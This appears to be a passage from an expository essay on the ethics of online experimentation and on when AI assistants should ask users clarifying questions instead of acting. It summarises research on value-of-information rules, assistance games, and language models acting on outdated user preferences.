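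Equipoise and low regret can still conflict. *Clip-OGD* (2023) shows that an experiment cannot both give almost everyone the better treatment and measure precisely how much better it is, because a precise estimate requires enough people to receive the worse one. A bandit algorithm gives more of its participants the better treatment than an evenly divided trial would, but it leaves future patients and doctors with a less precise comparison.

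### The risk of not experimenting

In 2014 Facebook faced public outrage over a study in which it changed how much emotional content more than half a million users saw. Writing for the Petrie-Flom Center (2015), Meyer objects to the usual criticism of experiments mainly because companies impose untested practices on people all the time. She argues that testing a practice without consent can be more ethical than imposing one version on everyone by intuition. She calls the tendency to see risk and unequal power only in the experiment the "A/B illusion".

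The Living Library's *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, a repost of a 2015 newspaper article, illustrates this argument with an employer who wants staff to save more for retirement and considers sending everyone a letter about how much their colleagues save. If savings then fall, the letter may have discouraged people, or the economy may have got worse. Sending the letter to a random half of the staff would show which explanation is right, but telling staff about the comparison could change how they respond.

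This is a strong argument for testing a change that a company would make anyway. It also applies to a greedy learner stuck on an inferior option. But it does not justify every option a learner might try. The employer chose between two plausible letters, whereas an optimistic learner may try something no one would have proposed for everybody. The argument also loses its force once the learner has good evidence about which option is better.

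It also matters who benefits from an experiment. Meyer describes one at the casino company Caesars, which set some slot machines to keep 7 per cent of the money players put in and left otherwise identical ones at 5 per cent. Players used both equally often, so the company moved all its machines to 7 per cent and earned over $300 million more in the following decade. It had used data from gamblers to take more money from later ones. Meyer leaves open whether the 7 per cent rate was unethical, but uses the case to show that what companies learn from experiments does not always benefit their customers.

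### What people think

In *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, Straub summarizes a 2024 survey on social-media experiments. Nearly 40 per cent of users ranked transparency as the most important factor, more than chose any other factor, including the purpose of the research and its effects on users. Many also found it ethically troubling for researchers to use bots or send private messages. These are opinions about experiments in general, so they do not show how many people would leave a service that ran one.

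Exploration can have more serious consequences for people who depend on a platform for income than for readers, who can skip an irrelevant article. Straub's letter responds to an article by Tim Weiss about how experiments affect gig workers looking for jobs through listing services. A worker may lose a day's pay if an algorithm tests a less effective way of showing their profile to employers.

Companies have also lost goodwill by running undisclosed experiments. In 2000, Amazon charged customers randomly varied prices for the same DVDs to learn how price affected demand, which *Beyond ATE* (2025) cites as an example of an experiment that can do lasting damage to a company's reputation. Setting the prices would have been a textbook bandit problem with the sale as the reward, but that reward did not include customers' anger at paying more than someone else.

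Straub doubts that ethical guidelines and self-regulation will be enough, and recommends involving users in decisions about experiments through citizen juries, advisory boards and design workshops. These groups could help decide which options an algorithm may try and how much risk is acceptable. They could not consent on behalf of each user, but they would give users some influence over experiments that are too numerous to approve one by one. Meyer reports that Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year by 2016.

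Exploration is easier to combine with transparency than with individual consent. A service could announce that about one recommendation in 30 is exploratory without saying which ones. Incentivized exploration already assumes that users know the policy. The service could also let people opt out. Those who did would still benefit from what the service learned from everyone else. If they differed from the people who stayed, the service would learn less about what suits them.

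## When should a system ask instead of trying?

A gambler has to play a slot machine to learn how often it pays out, but a service can ask readers whether they like opera. Answering may take a reader only a few seconds, while a service that experiments instead could show them hundreds of unwanted articles before it stops. But questions interrupt people, so a system needs a way to decide when an answer is worth the interruption.

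Decision theorists use the value of information, which is how much someone can expect a decision to improve if they learn something before making it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea to assistants built on language models. Write θ for what the user wants, b for the assistant's belief, which gives each possible θ a probability, and U(θ, a) for how well action a serves a user who wants θ. The value of acting immediately is

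V(b) = maxₐ Σ_θ b(θ)·U(θ, a).

If the user gives answer y to a question q, the assistant updates its belief to b_y. The value of information of the question is

VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y)·V(b_y) − V(b).

The assistant should ask if this is greater than c, the cost of the interruption.

### One flight and two possible preferences

Suppose a user tells an assistant to book a flight to London, but the assistant doesn't know whether the user wants the direct flight or the cheapest one. A wrong booking lowers the user's utility by 10 units, and a question lowers it by 1.

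Write p for the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong. Acting on the guess costs 10p on average, while asking costs 1 and leads to the right booking. The assistant should therefore ask if p is above 0.1, or in other words if it is less than 90 per cent sure. In general, asking is better when

p > (cost of a question) / (cost of a wrong act).

When there are only two possible preferences, the probability p that the assistant's best guess is wrong can't exceed 0.5. The assistant should therefore never ask if asking a question is more than half as bad as making a wrong booking.

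An optimistic learner would never ask, however uncertain it is, because asking is not the best action under either preference. It also has no reason to favor the likelier preference, since both bookings look perfect in their best case. If p is 0.3 and the optimist breaks the tie at random, it loses 5 units on average, compared with 3 for a greedy learner and 1 for an assistant that asks.

The optimist also ignores the stakes when it decides which preferences are plausible. Suppose it discards any preference with a probability below 5 per cent. If p is 0.04, it books the likelier flight without asking. That is reasonable if a mistake loses 10 units, but if a mistake loses 100, the expected loss is 4, compared with a loss of 1 from asking.

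A question is worth more if the answer will be useful again. If the user takes ten such trips and never complains about a bad booking, a wrong guess loses 100 units in total, so the assistant should ask unless it is 99 per cent sure.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. A language model estimated the probabilities and simulated the possible answers. The rule did at least as well as the best competing method in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers tuned the competing methods for each task. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, so the assistant asked more questions before diagnosing.

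The rule can still go wrong if its estimates are poor. In one set of tests, with the highest penalty per question, 0.20, the assistant scored −0.96 when it could have scored 0 by asking nothing. It may have overestimated how much the answers would help.

### Treating the person's goal as unknown

An assistance game is a way to describe how a system can learn what a person wants while helping them. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016. The person and the system receive the same reward, but only the person knows the goal that determines it. The system treats whatever the person says or does as evidence about that goal:

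new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(what the person did, given θ).

Suppose the assistant starts out 70 per cent sure that the user wants the direct flight. Sixty per cent of users who want the cheapest flight mention the price in their request, compared with 10 per cent of those who want the direct one. If this user mentions the price, the probability that they want the direct flight falls to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.18) = 28 per cent. If they don't, it rises to 84 per cent. The assistant learns something either way without asking, but at these costs it should still ask.

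In a bandit problem, the learner sees a reward after each choice, but in an assistance game it may never see the reward and may have to infer it from the person's behaviour. The system can also ask the person questions, and it has a reason to do so because the two share the same reward.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this framework to conversations. Its assistant, REVOIR, proposes several possible goals and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to candidate questions and estimates how much better it could act after each one. It asks only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify asking.

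REVOIR was tested in a simulated kitchen, where the assistant had to cook meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the hidden preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent, although it asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. An assistant that always asked did about six percentage points worse than REVOIR.

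A question can reduce uncertainty without improving the decision. If only one flight has seats left, asking which airline the user prefers tells the assistant something about the user but can't change the booking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with methods that aim to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, using ambiguous factual questions. With one of the language models, those methods gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions as REVOIR.

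Trying can also be better than asking if the user can easily correct a mistake. Suppose the assistant shows the user a proposed booking before paying, and reading and correcting a wrong proposal is a loss of 3 units for the user. Asking is then better only if p is above one third. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed corrections, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections instead. None of the other methods in this test did this. But REVOIR evaluates only one question at a time, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together.

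### Language models that act on old preferences

In October 2026, researchers at Meta and the University of Southern California reported that language models often act on a user's old preferences when people would rather the models checked with them first. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes preferences that are settled, uncertain or revised. For example, a user might say they prefer savoury food, later mention exploring local bakeries, and later still say they have come to enjoy something sweet.

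The researchers consider five ways to respond. An assistant can act on the known preference, ask an open question, confirm that the preference still holds, hedge by offering several options, or explicitly update the preference. They showed people 500 conversations in five languages, with three people judging each one, which gave about 1,500 judgments. The participants chose among replies that used different strategies:

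| Preference | Act on it | Confirm | Ask | Hedge | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 90.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Uncertain | 8.5% | 28.4% | 27.0% | 26.6% | 9.5% |
| Revised | 6.2% | 24.6% | 20.0% | 23.0% | 26.2% |

Participants strongly favored the assistant acting when a user's preference was settled. When the preference was uncertain, they split almost evenly between wanting the assistant to confirm, ask or hedge. The participants were professional annotators judging other people's conversations, so they didn't have to answer the assistant's questions themselves, and a busy user might be less patient.

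Dey and colleagues then tested eight language models on about 25,000 turns of simulated conversation. The models wrote their own replies and, in a separate test, picked one of four prepared replies, two of which used a suitable strategy. The averages were:

| Preference | Mainly acted on the known preference | Wrote a suitable reply | Picked a suitable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 83% | 83% | 90% |
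| Uncertain | 59% | 37% | 82% |
| Revised | 52% | 48% | 84% |

The models could usually recognize a suitable reply but often didn't write one. When the researchers told them which strategy to use, they used it on 95 per cent of turns, so the difficulty was in choosing one unaided.

These figures count only each reply's main strategy, and many replies acted on the old preference and then added a question. Even when Dey and colleagues counted every reply that used a suitable strategy anywhere, the average under uncertainty was only 49 per cent.

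Like a greedy learner, the models act on the best available record of the user and do too little to find out whether it still holds. More optimism would not necessarily help, since an optimistic learner might act on whichever preference could lead to the best result without asking the user.

The researchers tried five ways of prompting the models: explaining the strategies, supplying an accurate summary of the user's preferences, asking for step-by-step reasoning, giving examples, and generating five replies and keeping the best. None consistently solved the problem. Examples raised the share of suitable replies by 4.7 points for revised preferences but lowered it by 3.4 points for settled ones. The models tended to become more cautious overall, even when they should have acted. In a similar result for reasoning, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary models asked fewer questions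 when given more reasoning effort.

Training helped more. In four smaller open-weight models, Dey and colleagues found that they could read both the state of the preference and the strategy the model was about to use from its internal activity, but the two were barely connected. Reinforcement learning that scored only the replies raised the average share of suitable replies from 48.0 to 55.5 per cent. Adding a reward for connecting the two, so that the strategy read from the model's activity matched people's choices for that state, raised the share to 65.5 per cent. Simulated users still accepted only 48 per cent of the replies, up from 43.5 per cent without the extra reward.

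The strongest model in the tests, GPT-5.4, wrote suitable replies for 62 per cent of uncertain preferences and 68 per cent of revised ones. Newer models have since replaced some of those tested, including GPT-5.4, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, and may behave differently.

### Exploring by name

An option's name can also affect whether a language model tries it. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, August 2026) tested models on a bandit problem with three options whose rewards were fixed at 75, 50 and 25, so a model could find the best option by trying each one once.

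In one version, the model recommended clothes to a customer. The options had either random strings as names or descriptions that suggested how well each item would suit the customer. The researchers then swapped the descriptions of the best and worst options. The table shows regret as a percentage of the worst possible:

| Learner | Random names | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
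| Qwen3-32B | 16% | 4% | 86% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 47% | 7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 15% | 7% | 56% |
| UCB1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |

UCB1 doesn't use the options' names, so their accuracy doesn't affect it. The language models did better than UCB1 when the names were accurate because they could skip the inferior options. When the names were misleading, the models often kept choosing a poor option because its positive reward seemed good enough. Making all the rewards negative usually led to much more exploration, even though the differences between the options stayed the same.

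Warning the model that names might mislead usually increased exploration slightly, and also telling it to explore increased exploration more. Both prompts usually reduced regret when names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so the percentages are uncertain, but the largest effects are unlikely to be due to chance. A service that uses a language model to choose what to try could compare the model's choices under the original names and under neutral ones to see whether it is responding to the user or to the names.

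### Choosing questions for a new user

A system that decides to ask must also choose a useful question. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that language models tend to ask safe, generic questions that reveal little. Poor questions can also make replies worse. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 29 per cent of leading models' attempts to learn a user's preferences led to a reply that suited the user less well than a generic one.

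Their own method, CAPE, which they introduced in February 2026, uses what other people prefer to choose questions for someone new. It first studies complete preference profiles to learn which preferences tend to occur together. For a new user, it keeps a probability distribution over a hidden description z, such as the type of user, and updates it after each answer. It then asks about the preference v with the largest information gain,

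I(v; z) = H(z) − average of H(z | answer),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

Suppose a system serves two equally common types of user. In the first type, 90 per cent of users want a conversational tone, compared with 10 per cent in the second. Half of each type want short answers. The system is equally unsure how a new user will answer a question about tone or one about length. But asking about tone provides 0.53 bits of information about the user's type, while asking about length provides none. The answer about tone also helps the system predict preferences it hasn't asked about.

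In an example from the paper, two users ask why someone might walk to work. CAPE asks both whether they want a conversational tone. The first user strongly wants one, so CAPE next asks about humour, but the second strongly doesn't want one, so CAPE asks about formal definitions. CAPE finds all three of each user's important preferences within five questions. A model trained by reinforcement learning asks both users the same five questions and finds one preference for the first user and none for the second.

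Bose and colleagues scored replies from 0 (no knowledge of the user) to 100 (knowing the full profile). Across four kinds of reasoning task, CAPE averaged 80.8 after five questions, and the model trained by reinforcement learning averaged 68.5. Assuming that every user had average preferences gave about 75.5 without any questions. Most of CAPE's score therefore came from knowing what people usually want, and the five questions added about five points. Whether that gain justifies interrupting the user depends on the user and the task. CAPE chooses which questions to ask but doesn't decide whether to ask any, so a designer would still need something like the value-of-information rule to decide when to stop.

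A user's past choices may also make a question unnecessary. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that skips comparisons whose answers it can infer. For example, if a user has accepted slightly less clarity for a certain gain in accuracy, the system has little reason to ask whether they would accept the same loss for a larger gain. The language model may still be uncertain about the two responses, but the user's earlier choice indicates which one they would prefer.

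Other recommenders learn about new users by trying items. *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* (Zhu, An and Ji, 2026) describes one that first chooses a broad aspect to explore, such as a film's genre or mood, then a feature within it and finally a film. It can use upper confidence bounds at each step. Users don't have to describe their tastes, but the system will recommend some films they don't like as it learns.

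### Tiring questions and unreliable answers

The penalty for asking a question is the least certain part of the calculation. Dong and colleagues assume the same penalty for every question, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, in their question-answering tests, penalise messages that exceed a word limit. Neither measured how much questions bothered real people. If people get tired, later questions should carry a larger penalty. In the flight example, if successive questions carry penalties of 1, 2 and 3 units, the third is worth asking only if it has a more than 30 per cent chance of preventing a mistake.

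*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task, and that people need time to recover from a badly timed one. An assistant might do better to ask its questions together at the start than to interrupt repeatedly. Questions can also intrude on a user's privacy, for instance by asking about medical symptoms, so Dong and colleagues argue that users should be able to decline to answer.

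People's answers may differ from their choices. Someone may say they want long articles and then open quizzes. The answer may reflect what they wish they read, and the quizzes may be a temptation they would rather resist, so neither answers nor choices are always the better guide. In the assistance-game approach, a system can treat both as evidence, but it needs a reasonable model of how each relates to the person's goal.

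Unreliable answers also make questions less valuable. Suppose the user's answer about flights is wrong 10 per cent of the time, whichever flight they want. If the assistant asks and follows the answer, it loses 1 unit for the question and an average of 1 more for wrong bookings. Asking is then worthwhile only if p is above 0.2, twice the earlier threshold. In general, the threshold rises by the chance of a wrong answer.

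Simulated users can hide these problems. Bose and colleagues found that when their simulated user elaborated on each answer, the model trained by reinforcement learning began to make up earlier statements by the user. The simulator accepted them, whereas a real user might have objected. Their tests also don't cover noisy or inconsistent answers, or people who haven't formed a preference yet.

### When people are still learning what they like

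Someone who has never heard opera may not know whether they like it, so asking them can't replace letting them hear it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a system can help such a person. In each round, the person suggests an option, and the system either accepts it or chooses another. The person then experiences the reward and can learn from it. The system sees the person's next suggestion but never the reward.

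If a system treats a person's suggestions as settled preferences, both can get stuck on the worse option. Suppose the person always suggests the option with the best average so far, and the system always chooses the option the person has suggested most often. If a bad first experience turns the person away from the better option, the system keeps choosing the other one, and neither has a reason to try the better one again.

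Chan and colleagues prove that the system can avoid this if the person suggests the option with the best average more often than any other. The system tries every option occasionally, at a decreasing rate, and otherwise chooses the person's most frequent suggestion. The person gets enough experience to form an opinion, and the average regret per round tends to zero.

People who learn badly on their own can still be easy to help. For example, someone might use the simple strategy of repeating an option after a success and switching after a failure. Alone, they keep returning to inferior options. But a system that knows their strategy can tell from their next suggestion whether the last option succeeded, so it can learn as much as if it saw the rewards directly. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, a system helping this type of person had an average regret of 3.5, close to the best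 unassisted learner's 3.2.

The simulations also tested a system that assumed the person already knew which option was best. Four of the five types of learner did worse with its help than with none. A person who usually chose the option with the best average so far gained about 2.1 successes over 50 rounds from a system that correctly modelled how they learned, but lost about 4 with the one that assumed they already knew. The fifth type, a noisy optimistic learner that researchers have used to model human behaviour, benefited from both systems.

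In another version, the system had to choose between picking an option itself and letting the person pick. It learned to try the options evenly at first so that the person could form an opinion, then let the person pick, and finally settle on what they chose. When it assumed that the person already knew what they liked, it skipped the first stage. A music service could do the same by playing a new listener several kinds of opera before asking which they want to hear again.

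Chan and colleagues simulated people using simple strategies, and a system designed for one strategy often reduced the rewards of simulated people who used another. A designer would therefore need evidence about how real people explore on their own before relying on this kind of help.
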